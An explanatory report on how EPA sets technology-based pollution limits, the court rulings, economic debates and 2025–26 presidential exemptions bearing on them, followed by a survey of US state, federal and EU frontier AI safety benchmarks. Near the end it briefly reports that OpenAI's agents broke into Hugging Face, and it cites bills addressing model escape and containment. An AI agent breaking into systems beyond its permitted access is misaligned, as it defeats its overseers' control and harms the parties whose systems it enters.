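EPA sometimes uses one pollutant to represent several others. In the boiler rule, it limited carbon monoxide as a stand-in for many toxic organic compounds, because poor combustion produces both. The court accepted this link but sent the carbon monoxide limits back to EPA, which had not looked into commenters' evidence that some methods could reduce the organic compounds without affecting carbon monoxide. If the best boilers used such methods, a ranking by carbon monoxide might miss them. The limits stayed in force while EPA reconsidered them.

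### Who is in the pool

For the sewage rule, EPA surveyed nine sewage authorities whose incinerators had what it considered the best controls. It then added data from state records, which showed lower emissions of some pollutants than at the plants it had picked. The D.C. Circuit took this as strong evidence that other factors mattered, such as an incinerator's age, design or operation. The court told EPA to explain why controls were still a good guide to the best performers.

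EPA also had too few results for some pollutants to cover 12 percent of the country's 204 sewage incinerators. It used a formula to calculate the minimum number of test results it needed, which was 11 for one type of incinerator and 14 for the other. It had at least 12 and 15. Sentelle was suspicious that EPA had only narrowly met these minimums, because the agency had chosen most of the numbers in the formula. If it had set the margin of error at 15 percent instead of 20, it would have needed 14 results for the first type and wouldn't have had enough. The court allowed EPA to estimate from a small sample, but only if it could justify the numbers it chose.

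Subcategories give EPA more control over the pool. Suppose the six cleanest plants in the invented category of 50 burn gas and the other 44 burn coal. The six cleanest coal plants emit 8, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 13 units. If EPA treats all the plants as one group, the floor is 4.0 for everyone. If it separates them by fuel, the floor for coal plants rises to 10, while the floor for gas plants falls to 3.4 because the best-five rule now applies to them. The 44 coal plants get a much easier limit, and EPA has not ignored any of the best performers in either group.

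EPA made a change of this kind for sewage incinerators. It first proposed that every new incinerator match the best unit of the cleaner type. Cities pointed out that an old incinerator counts as new after a large enough upgrade, so a strict limit might discourage upgrades. EPA then gave the dirtier type its own floor, but it refused to create further groups for backup incinerators and other special cases because nobody had sent it emissions tests for them. The court upheld that refusal. It generally defers to EPA about subcategories, so a company that wants one needs to give EPA data.

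The court is much stricter once EPA has defined a group of sources. EPA grouped boilers mainly by fuel, and a boiler could fall into some groups if the fuel made up as little as 10 percent of what it burned. But EPA calculated the floor for existing boilers using only those where that fuel made up at least 90 percent, and the floor for new boilers using only those where it made up 100 percent. A boiler that burned 20 percent solid fuel and 80 percent natural gas could therefore be subject to the solid-fuel limits even though EPA hadn't counted its low emissions when setting them. Some of the boilers that EPA left out were among the best performers in their group, and a few were the very best.

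EPA argued that these boilers were not typical. In its 2016 ruling, the D.C. Circuit held that a subcategory must "take the bitter with the sweet." Every source in the subcategory has its emissions counted toward the floor, and unusually good performance is a reason for a stricter limit. The court did not object to the 10 percent rule itself. EPA could have drawn the subcategories more narrowly, but it had to use the same definition to decide which sources must comply and which performed best.

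The court at first struck down the affected limits. Later in 2016 it agreed to leave them in force while EPA prepared new ones, because removing them would have left many boilers with no limits. EPA did not issue the 34 replacement limits until 2022, so for six years after the ruling boilers operated under limits calculated without some of the best performers.

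## Effects on pollution, costs and innovation

American rivers and air are much cleaner than they were when Congress adopted technology-based standards. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement the standards caused, because EPA applies each limit to a whole industry at about the same time. Researchers therefore have no group of similar plants not subject to the limit to use as a comparison, so most of the evidence is indirect.

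### Cleaner water

*Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2019), the largest study of water quality under the Act, is based on 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 monitoring sites. Most kinds of pollution declined, and the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. But pollution was already falling before 1972, and the rate of decline slowed over time.

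The slowdown doesn't prove that the industrial limits failed. The first reductions are usually the cheapest, and without the limits a growing economy might have made the water dirtier. Comparing the years before and after 1972 can't show whether the limits worked, because the federal government was also paying cities to build sewage works. Keiser and Shapiro could measure the effect of those grants because cities received them at different times. They compared the water upstream and downstream of each sewage works and found that the grants made it cleaner, but no similar comparison was possible for the industrial limits.

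Studies of enforcement offer better evidence that limits change what plants do. *Effectiveness of the EPA's Regulatory Enforcement* (Magat and Viscusi, 1990) found that an inspection cut a pulp or paper mill's discharge of BOD by about 20 percent in the early 1980s. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one additional fine reduced violations by mills across the same state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills evidently responded when they thought a regulator would enforce their permits. But these studies measure the effect of enforcing a limit, and can't show how much a mill would have discharged if EPA had never set one.

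Some officials had given up on Congress's goal of ending all discharges before the 1985 deadline arrived. Van Putten and Jackson quote EPA's deputy head, John Hernandez, who told a Senate subcommittee in 1982 that literal zero was unattainable because better instruments would keep detecting smaller traces.

### Toxic air pollution

In a 2014 report to Congress, EPA estimated that controls on factories and other stationary sources were keeping about 1.5 million tons of toxic pollutants out of the air each year. It also reported that benzene in the air had fallen by 66 percent between 1994 and 2009. MACT standards for refineries and chemical plants probably contributed to the fall, but so did cleaner petrol and cars, which EPA regulates under other parts of the law.

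The strongest example of a large effect is the reduction in mercury from power plants. EPA issued the first national limits in 2012, and it estimated that mercury emissions fell 86 percent between 2010 and 2017. NRDC, which has sued to defend the later, stricter limits, credits the 2012 limits with cutting mercury by 90 percent and other toxic metals by 80 percent.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because cheap natural gas was pushing coal out of the market. Coal-fired generation fell by about 35 percent over the same years, to 65 percent of its earlier level, while mercury emissions fell to 14 percent of theirs. Mercury per unit of coal power therefore fell to roughly 22 percent of its earlier level (0.14 ÷ 0.65), a drop of nearly 80 percent that closing plants at random could not have achieved. But the plants that closed were often old and dirty, several states had their own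 mercury limits, and equipment that companies installed to control sulphur dioxide also captured some mercury. The federal limits probably caused much of the remaining fall, but this calculation can't be used to work out how much.

In 2011 EPA expected the power plant limits to cost $9.6 billion a year and bring benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion. Almost all of those benefits came from reducing fine particles, which are not on the list of toxic pollutants. EPA valued the reduction in mercury at only $4 million to $6 million a year, partly because it could not express most of mercury's effects in money.

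### The case against uniform limits

Even if the limits worked, the country may have paid too much for the result. Two law professors, Ackerman and Stewart (1985), argued in *Reforming Environmental Law* that uniform limits based on the best available technology waste money because they ignore differences in what it costs plants to cut pollution and in how much harm the pollution does.

Suppose that two plants each emit 100 tons of a pollutant and a uniform limit makes each of them cut 50 tons. The first plant can cut pollution for $100 a ton and the second for $900:

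uniform limit: (50 × $100) + (50 × $900) = $50,000

all cuts at the cheaper plant: 100 × $100 = $10,000

The total reduction is 100 tons either way, but the uniform limit costs five times as much. Subcategories reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because costs also vary within a group and between industries. Under the water rules, for example, chemical makers paid more than four times as much per pound as some paper mills, though the figures are from different years and cover somewhat different pollutants.

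Ackerman and Stewart proposed tradable permits instead. The government would cap total pollution and let companies buy and sell the right to emit, so the plants that could cut pollution most cheaply would do most of the cutting. They thought this would also encourage innovation, because a company that found a better method could sell the permits it no longer needed. Under a technology-based limit, a plant that already complies gains nothing from cutting further, and a company that develops a better control may only prompt the regulator to require it.

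In 1990, Congress introduced the MACT floor and, in the same law, created a trading programme for sulphur dioxide from power plants. This came close to a test of trading against uniform standards. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, estimated that trading could eventually save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a uniform limit on emission rates, but companies did not realise these savings in the first two years. The uniform limit in the comparison let plants choose how to meet it, so the estimate fairly measures the cost of uniformity itself.

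### What regulators can actually find out

Latin (1985) answered the efficiency argument in *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*. He argued that critics were comparing uniform standards in practice with alternatives in theory. To match each limit to local costs and harms, a regulator has to know them, and it usually doesn't. Each adjustment also gives a company something to dispute. Uniform standards need less information, produce more predictable results, leave fewer openings for delay or political pressure, and are more likely to survive in court.

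In *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, Wagner (2000) extended the defence by arguing that regulators can write such standards relatively quickly and enforce them easily, and that competing firms face the same demands. EPA's record on toxic air pollutants supports her point about speed, because the agency issued standards much faster once it no longer had to find a safe level of risk first.

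Latin's argument works best against proposals to tailor limits to each plant. It is weaker against tradable permits, because the regulator doesn't need to know companies' costs if trading reveals them. Ackerman and Stewart themselves argued that an agency running a permit market would no longer have to study each industry's technology and would only have to check that a plant's emissions matched its permits.

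But that check needs accurate, nearly continuous measurement. Power plants have instruments in their chimneys that record sulphur dioxide around the clock, which is a large part of why trading worked there. For many toxic pollutants, EPA has only a few short tests. A regulator can use these to catch a plant far over a limit, but they would be a poor way to count the tons being traded.

Trading also works less well for pollutants, especially toxic ones, that do their damage close to the source. In the example above, if the cheaper plant is on an empty coast and the more expensive one is beside a school, moving all the cuts to the coast saves $40,000 but leaves the children breathing twice as much pollution. EPA tried trading for power plant mercury in 2005, but the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in 2008 because the agency had taken power plants off the list of regulated sources without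 making the findings the law required. The court did not decide whether trading was a suitable way to control a toxic metal.

Each side is right under different conditions. Uniform limits waste money where a regulator can measure emissions well and a ton of pollution does similar harm wherever it comes from. But where measurement is poor or the harm is local, a better-targeted system needs information that may not exist, or that may cost more than the system saves.

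### How far one plant can move a standard

Ackerman and Stewart's worry about innovation applies especially to standards based on the best performers, because a leading plant's own results help set the rule. If the standard is the single best plant's emissions level, a one-unit cut by that plant tightens the standard by one unit. If the standard is an average of six plants, the same cut tightens it by one-sixth of a unit, and if it is an average of five, by one-fifth.

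The invented category of 50 plants, in which the six cleanest emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 units, shows the difference. The last column applies the average of five to the same leaders, as if the category were small:

| Change | Single best | Average of six | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.40 |
| The leader cuts from 2 to 1 | 1.00 | 3.83 | 3.20 |
| One plant cuts from 3 to 2 | 2.00 | 3.83 | 3.20 |
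| The sixth plant cuts from 7 to 6 | 2.00 | 3.83 | 3.40 |

Under a single-best standard, only the leading plant can move the limit, unless another plant overtakes it. An average spreads this influence across the group, but a company has more of it if it owns several of the leading plants, which is more likely in a concentrated industry. For example, a company that owned three of the six plants would lower the average by half a unit if it cut emissions by one unit at each.

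The allowance for variability can make a standard looser when the best plant improves. Suppose EPA has one test result for each of the six plants and applies its upper prediction limit, with three runs in a compliance test. The six results have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.79, which gives a limit of 8.3. If the best plant cuts from 2 to 1, the mean falls to 3.83, but the results are more spread out, so the standard deviation rises to 2.04 and the limit rises to 8.7.

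If the sixth plant cuts from 7 to 6 instead, the spread narrows and the limit falls to 7.3. Under this formula, the dirtiest plant in the leading group has far more influence than the cleanest. EPA usually has more data, which makes the allowance smaller, but a leader far ahead of the others can still widen the spread. The simple fractions therefore describe the average before EPA adds its allowance, and the limit that plants must meet may change quite differently.

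### Holding back or racing ahead

Economists have made two opposite predictions about how companies respond. Yao (1988), in *Strategic Responses to Automobile Emissions Control*, modelled a regulator that doesn't know how much car makers can achieve and learns from what they do. If good results lead to a stricter rule later, the industry has a reason to invest less in research and to appear less capable than it is. Economists call this a ratchet effect because the standard only gets stricter.

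Puller (2006), in *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards*, added competition between firms. A company that finds a cheaper way to control pollution may want the regulator to require that level of control from all firms, because its rivals will then have to spend more than it does. Such a company would innovate more than it otherwise would and tell the regulator about its innovations.

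A simple expression contains both predictions. For an improvement of one unit, the leader's net gain is roughly:

net gain = v − c + w × (b − a)

The improvement is worth *v* to the leader regardless of the rules, for example in saved materials, and it costs *c*. The weight *w* is how far the standard moves for each unit the leader improves, which is 1 for a single-best standard and 1/6 for an average of six. When the standard becomes one unit stricter, the leader gains *b* because its rivals face it and loses *a* because the leader faces it too.

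The leader has an incentive to hold back if a is larger than b, and to race ahead if b is larger. An average of six cuts both incentives to a sixth, so it protects well against companies that hide what they can do, but it also removes most of the strategic reward for doing better than everyone else. Which formula produces more innovation depends on whether a or b is usually larger.

The leader's loss a can be above zero even though the leader already meets the standard, because the company may own other, dirtier plants. It also loses room for bad days, and under a single-best standard the only room left is the variability allowance.

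The clearest evidence of companies holding back cleaner technology comes from car makers. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American manufacturers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled the same year without admitting the conspiracy. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to clean it further. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

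In both cases the authorities alleged or found that companies had acted together. Holding back is risky for a company acting alone, since a rival or a supplier may reveal what is possible. For example, a California law of 1960 made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had approved at least two workable devices. The car makers said they could not have controls ready until the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and the car makers then found that they could fit controls to their 1966 models.

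DuPont's behaviour also gives some support to Puller's prediction. The company, the largest maker of ozone-damaging chemicals, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it was better placed than most competitors to sell substitutes. But the scientific evidence was also growing stronger, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced DuPont.

The dispute over MACT for oil refineries was similar. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's 1996 audit, *Development of Maximum Achievable Control Technology Standards*, large refiners, mostly in cities, had already upgraded their equipment to meet earlier rules. Small rural refiners had not, and they could least afford to. EPA first sent a questionnaire only to the large companies, because their technology would determine the standard. It had to send a second after the small refiners complained. A strict floor would have cost the small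 refiners more, but the large ones had installed their controls because the law required it, so the dispute isn't evidence that they innovated to hurt their rivals.

None of this directly tests whether a single-best standard or an average produces more innovation. The nearest evidence compares technology-based limits with trading. Popp (2003), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, studied patents for scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from power plant exhaust. Before 1990, new coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed up to 90 percent of the gas. Inventors obtained more patents in that period than after trading began, but their inventions mainly made scrubbers cheaper to run. The later inventions made scrubbers remove more pollution. This fits the view that a fixed limit encourages companies to reach it more cheaply but gives them little reason to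 go beyond it.

### Late rules and old limits

Standards tighten over time only if the regulator keeps updating them, and EPA has seldom done so on time. The law required standards for a quarter of the listed categories of toxic air sources by November 1994, another quarter by November 1997 and the rest by November 2000. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that by March 1995, EPA had issued nine standards covering 20 of the 174 categories. Courts had set deadlines for the other 25 categories due in 1994.

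Court orders did more than Congress's deadlines to make the EPA issue rules. An EPA official told the auditors that the agency put off decisions and issued few rules when it had only statutory deadlines, but had to decide when it was under a court order. Even with a court order, the refinery standard took four and a half years. A standard for magnetic tape factories took about four years, even though the industry had fewer than 30 plants and cooperated from early on.

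The auditors found two gaps that delay alone doesn't explain. EPA had not created the separate category for research facilities that Congress required, and five of the nine finished standards exempted these facilities while the other four did not mention them. Some of these facilities ran full-scale production for long periods and sold the output as test products. The auditors thought a company could call a plant a research facility to escape the rules.

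The other gap was in the formula, which would require nothing if the median source had no controls, as when only two of a category's five sources had them. EPA called this a "negative" floor. It had not yet happened, but officials expected it in the later standards, which covered smaller industries with fewer controls. They still preferred not to ask Congress for a clearer formula, because they thought the fixed percentages strengthened their position against industry. The D.C. Circuit closed part of this gap in 2000 by ruling that EPA must set a limit even where no plant uses controls.

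The auditors also saw why companies might be reluctant to supply the data. EPA was working with two states on a standard for makers of baker's yeast, an industry with 13 plants and about six owners. One company feared that its confidential information would reach a competitor based in one of those states. The project still went well, partly because the required improvements would increase yeast yields and more than pay for themselves.

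Water limits have aged more than air standards. The Clean Water Act tells EPA to review BAT limits at least every five years and revise them if appropriate. In *The Clean Water Act at 50* (2022), the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, found that about two-thirds of EPA's limits for 59 industries were more than 30 years old. Some old limits may still be adequate, for example where an industry has shrunk or no better treatment exists, but EPA has not always had the information to judge. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that EPA's first screening of industries ranked them mainly by how much toxic pollution they still released and gave little weight to whether better treatment had become available.

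This weakens the ratchet argument as an account of American pollution law, because a company that expects its limit to last for thirty years has little reason to hide a better method. Individual permits may be a partial exception. Van Putten and Jackson describe an "antibacksliding" rule that generally bars regulators from relaxing a limit once it is in a plant's permit, so a plant that accepts a strict limit may be stuck with it. For national standards, though, the more common failure has been that companies improved and the rule did not change. Companies would have a much stronger incentive to hide better methods under a law that recalculated its benchmark every year or two.

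The rule for chemical plants shows how long revision can take. EPA issued the original MACT standard in 1994 and reviewed it in 2006. The next review was due in 2014, but EPA did not finish it until 2024. The new rule tightened controls on several carcinogens, including ethylene oxide, a gas used to make plastics and to sterilise medical devices. EPA expected it to reduce toxic emissions by more than 6,200 tons a year. The President exempted many plants before they had to comply with the rule's main new requirements.

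### Presidential exemptions since 2025

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the President exempt a source from a toxic air standard for up to two years at a time if the technology to meet the standard is "not available" and the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States. According to NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters*, no president had used the power before 2025.

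In March 2025 EPA set up an email address where companies could request exemptions from air quality rules. Olalde (2026) obtained about 3,000 pages of the correspondence for *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*, published by the news organisation ProPublica. Companies only had to send an email, and according to EPA, its air quality experts played no meaningful part in deciding who qualified.

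In 2025, President Donald Trump issued seven proclamations exempting about 180 facilities. They covered a third of coal-fired power plants, nearly half of commercial sterilisers, and every coke oven and every plant that processes taconite, a low-grade iron ore. The July proclamation for chemical makers (Federal Register, *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources To Promote American Chemical Manufacturing Security*, 2025) exempted 50 plants, nearly a quarter of those under the 2024 rule according to NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump*.

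A proclamation of 9 July 2026 exempted more chemical plants (Office of the Federal Register, *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources To Promote American Chemical Manufacturing Security*, 2026). It came only days before plants had to start complying with parts of the rule, according to a statement by the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups suing (*Trump administration hands out unlawful air pollution exemptions to more petrochemical facilities*). By October 2026, the exemptions covered 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, according to a New York Times investigation (Lipton and Joselow, *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*, 2026). About 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one of them.

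The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Grants Further Regulatory Relief from Burdensome EPA Restrictions* (2026) defends the exemptions on supply grounds, saying the companies make chemicals needed for semiconductors, medical sterilisation and defence. The exempted plants must still meet the standards that applied before the 2024 rule.

Keeping such plants open could be a legitimate reason for an exemption, but the law also requires that the technology be unavailable, and the evidence that it is unavailable is weak. Lipton and Joselow reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents and found that the equipment was readily accessible and that companies had given little detail to support their national security claims. NRDC adds that much of the chemical rule consists of better working practices, such as checking for leaks more often. Unavailability is especially hard to show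 for a limit based on a MACT floor, because other plants have already achieved that level of performance. A company might still argue that it cannot get the equipment in time, or that the equipment won't work at its plant.

It is too early to measure what the exemptions have done to pollution. Political Wire's *Trump Waived the Pollution Rules at a Texas Plant* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that, over five days in August 2026, experts detected carcinogens in the air near an exempted chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, at levels well above what the federal government considers safe. People near the plant face a real risk, but five days of data cannot show how much lower it would have been under the new rule.

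NRDC also blames the exemptions for a surge in pollution from coal plants in 2025. The exemptions probably did not cause the surge directly, because the limits they lifted would not have applied until July 2027, and the plants generated more electricity in 2025 than the year before. The exemptions could still have affected pollution before then if companies cancelled planned controls, as the groups suing over the coal plants say some did.

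Environmental groups have challenged the exemptions in several lawsuits. They argue that the President must judge each facility separately rather than excuse large parts of an industry at once. Because they are suing over a decision by the President, they rely partly on the claim that he acted *ultra vires*, or beyond his legal powers. One of their lawyers wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that courts had recently accepted such claims in other disputes, including one over sending the National Guard to Chicago.

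The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* records that the judge put the case about 68 coal plants on hold in September 2025 because EPA's planned repeal of the stricter limits could make the dispute irrelevant. The groups objected that EPA could avoid review indefinitely in this way, but the judge refused to reconsider. EPA notified the court of its final action in February 2026, and the case was stayed in March. By late July, the court had not granted the groups any relief.

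The case about the 50 chemical plants has gone further. In January 2026 the government asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the groups had no right to sue because they had not shown that every exempted plant injured them (Kim, 2026, *Trump Says Court Can't Review Rule Delay For Chemical Cos*). The groups asked for judgment in their favour in March, and the government asked for judgment in its own favour in May, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

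As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether any of the exemptions is lawful, so they remain in force. The President can renew them, but the chemical companies may not need renewals, because EPA is also rewriting the chemical rule (Gardiner 2026, *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled*).

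## Benchmarks written into AI laws and proposals

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI safeguards, and a bill in Congress would override much of them. Most of these texts refer to accepted industry practice, and often a developer only has to explain how it takes that practice into account. None measures what the leading developers achieve and makes the others match it, as EPA's rules do for polluters. The effect of each text therefore depends on whose practice it refers to and how closely a developer must follow that practice.

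### State laws and industry consensus

California acted first, enacting SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The law requires each large frontier developer to write, carry out and publish a frontier AI framework. According to the legislature's digest of the bill, reproduced by CalMatters, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices."

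Despite the phrase "best practices", this is a common-practice benchmark, because a practice becomes an industry consensus only when most of the industry accepts it. A safeguard that one leading company uses and its rivals reject would not count. One advantage over EPA's older water limits is that the benchmark keeps up with the industry without anyone having to revise it, but it would also fall if the industry became laxer.

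The duty is also mild. The developer only has to describe its approach in a published framework and then follow it. The state can hold the developer to those promises, but the developer largely decides how much to promise.

SB 53 does contain a stricter idea, the legislature's finding that safety will partly depend on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025). As a legal duty, this would be an absolute test, because the care required would depend on the danger and not on what other companies do. But it appears in the opening findings, where the legislature also declared that its aim was more transparency. The law firm commentary *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) describes the act as a step back from direct rules on how developers operate.

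Legislators had weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, a state agency will send the legislature recommended changes each year.

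New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill that the legislature passed required companies to have "reasonable" safety protocols and safeguards, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The ban on release was an absolute test. A developer with the best safeguards in the industry would have violated the ban if the remaining risk was still unreasonable, while one with ordinary safeguards could have complied if its model was not very dangerous.

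Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the amended version is much closer to California's approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

The third law is Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of the act to the California and New York laws. The act uses California's phrase about industry-consensus best practices. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which makes it harder for a developer to ignore its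 obligations but does not change the benchmark.

Illinois comes closer to a best-performer standard in a passage on what developers publish about each model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes it as encouraging disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices." The passage is explicitly not a requirement, and it covers disclosure, not the safeguards themselves. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January 2028.

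### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats in the House, contains both a common-practice benchmark and an absolute test. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors drew it from the broader Great American AI Act.

The part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on frontier AI frameworks contains the common-practice wording. It requires a large developer to include information on how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" for reducing risk. "Widely-accepted" serves the same purpose as "industry-consensus" in California. As in California, the developer explains how it uses these practices and must then comply with its own framework.

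The federal bill goes further by creating an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks. The regulations must cover every topic on the bill's list, but the bill doesn't give a benchmark for them. The Under Secretary could require only a section on each topic, or could try to require the best developer's practices. For many companies, the regulations would probably matter more than the words "widely-accepted."

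The absolute test is the bill's definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk," given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

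The bill gives no formula for the comparison, but a simple reading would multiply each outcome by its probability. Suppose that a model should bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion:

expected loss: 0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

The model passes because its $50 billion in benefits exceeds the $10 billion expected loss. Even if a rival had a cheap safeguard that would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1 percent and the expected loss to $1 billion, the developer could pass the test without it. If the model's benefits were worth only $5 billion, however, it would pass only with the safeguard.

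The test can therefore require less than the best developer already does, or more than any developer has achieved. Unlike Senator Muskie's cost test for BPT, it compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so a regulator applying the bill would not have to ask whether one more safeguard was worth having.

Private assessors licensed by the Under Secretary would apply the test. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls it the benchmark for these "independent verification organizations," or IVOs. An IVO would examine a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models the company uses only internally. It would report at least every six months and recommend corrections where it found the safeguards inadequate.

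Each applicant for a licence would propose its own metrics and methods, so two IVOs might reach different conclusions about the same safeguards. To limit this, the bill allows a licence only if every part of the applicant's plan is adequate for the test. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to fall short. The IVO can avoid this by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out that remedy.

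Only the largest companies would have to hire an IVO. The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each higher tier also has the duties of those below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
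| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Have an IVO assess whether safeguards are adequate |

A large developer's yearly auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. A company that spends $5 billion on AI in three years could therefore pass its audit with weak safeguards, unless the Under Secretary's regulations required more. If a model posed a present or impending catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the developer's work on it for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full finding.

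The reviews are much more frequent than EPA's. The Under Secretary must review the minimum requirements at least once a year, and each large developer must do the same for its framework, but neither has to tighten anything. The Under Secretary updates the requirements as "necessary or appropriate," much like EPA when it reviews its air standards, and a developer updates its framework if it thinks it should. The Under Secretary also reviews the thresholds in the table at least every two years but may only raise them, so the law might cover fewer companies over time but could not be extended to smaller ones.

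A developer that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the summary, the targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws. If Congress passed the bill, its two benchmarks would largely displace the states' benchmarks.

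That does not look imminent. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). He also wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have passed the House by early December.

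### The European Union's code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, uses a stricter term, the "state of the art." Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories to the code that make the most capable models commit to a state-of-the-art safety framework and to testing methods that are at least state of the art. The code's glossary defines best practice as what developers accept among themselves, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. The code is therefore the closest of these texts to a best-performer standard. It may be stricter than one, because the forefront of research can be ahead of every company. EPA has similar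 freedom under BAT when it bases a limit on a pilot plant.

But the code applies this benchmark most clearly to frameworks and testing. It calls for safeguards that are "appropriate" and keep the risk acceptable. That is an absolute test, although each developer writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could therefore be required to test a model with the most advanced methods available, but could then use fairly ordinary safeguards if the tests showed that the risk was low enough.

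The code also has a "similarly safe or safer" clause that lets a developer do less to assess a new model, for example by not bringing in outside evaluators. The new model must be no more capable in the relevant ways than a reference model whose risks are acceptable, and nothing else about it can make it more dangerous. To make the comparison, the developer must know a lot about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which it will know for its own earlier models but seldom for a competitor's. Developers will therefore mostly use the clause to compare their own models, and it doesn't require anyone to match the safest model on the market.

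### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed through its AI business, xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. A company should have:

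- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the whole system and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

This list of checks doesn't require any particular level of safety. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's own controls work, so a company with modest controls that work as planned could get a good report.

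*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December that each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aims to convene its board committee.

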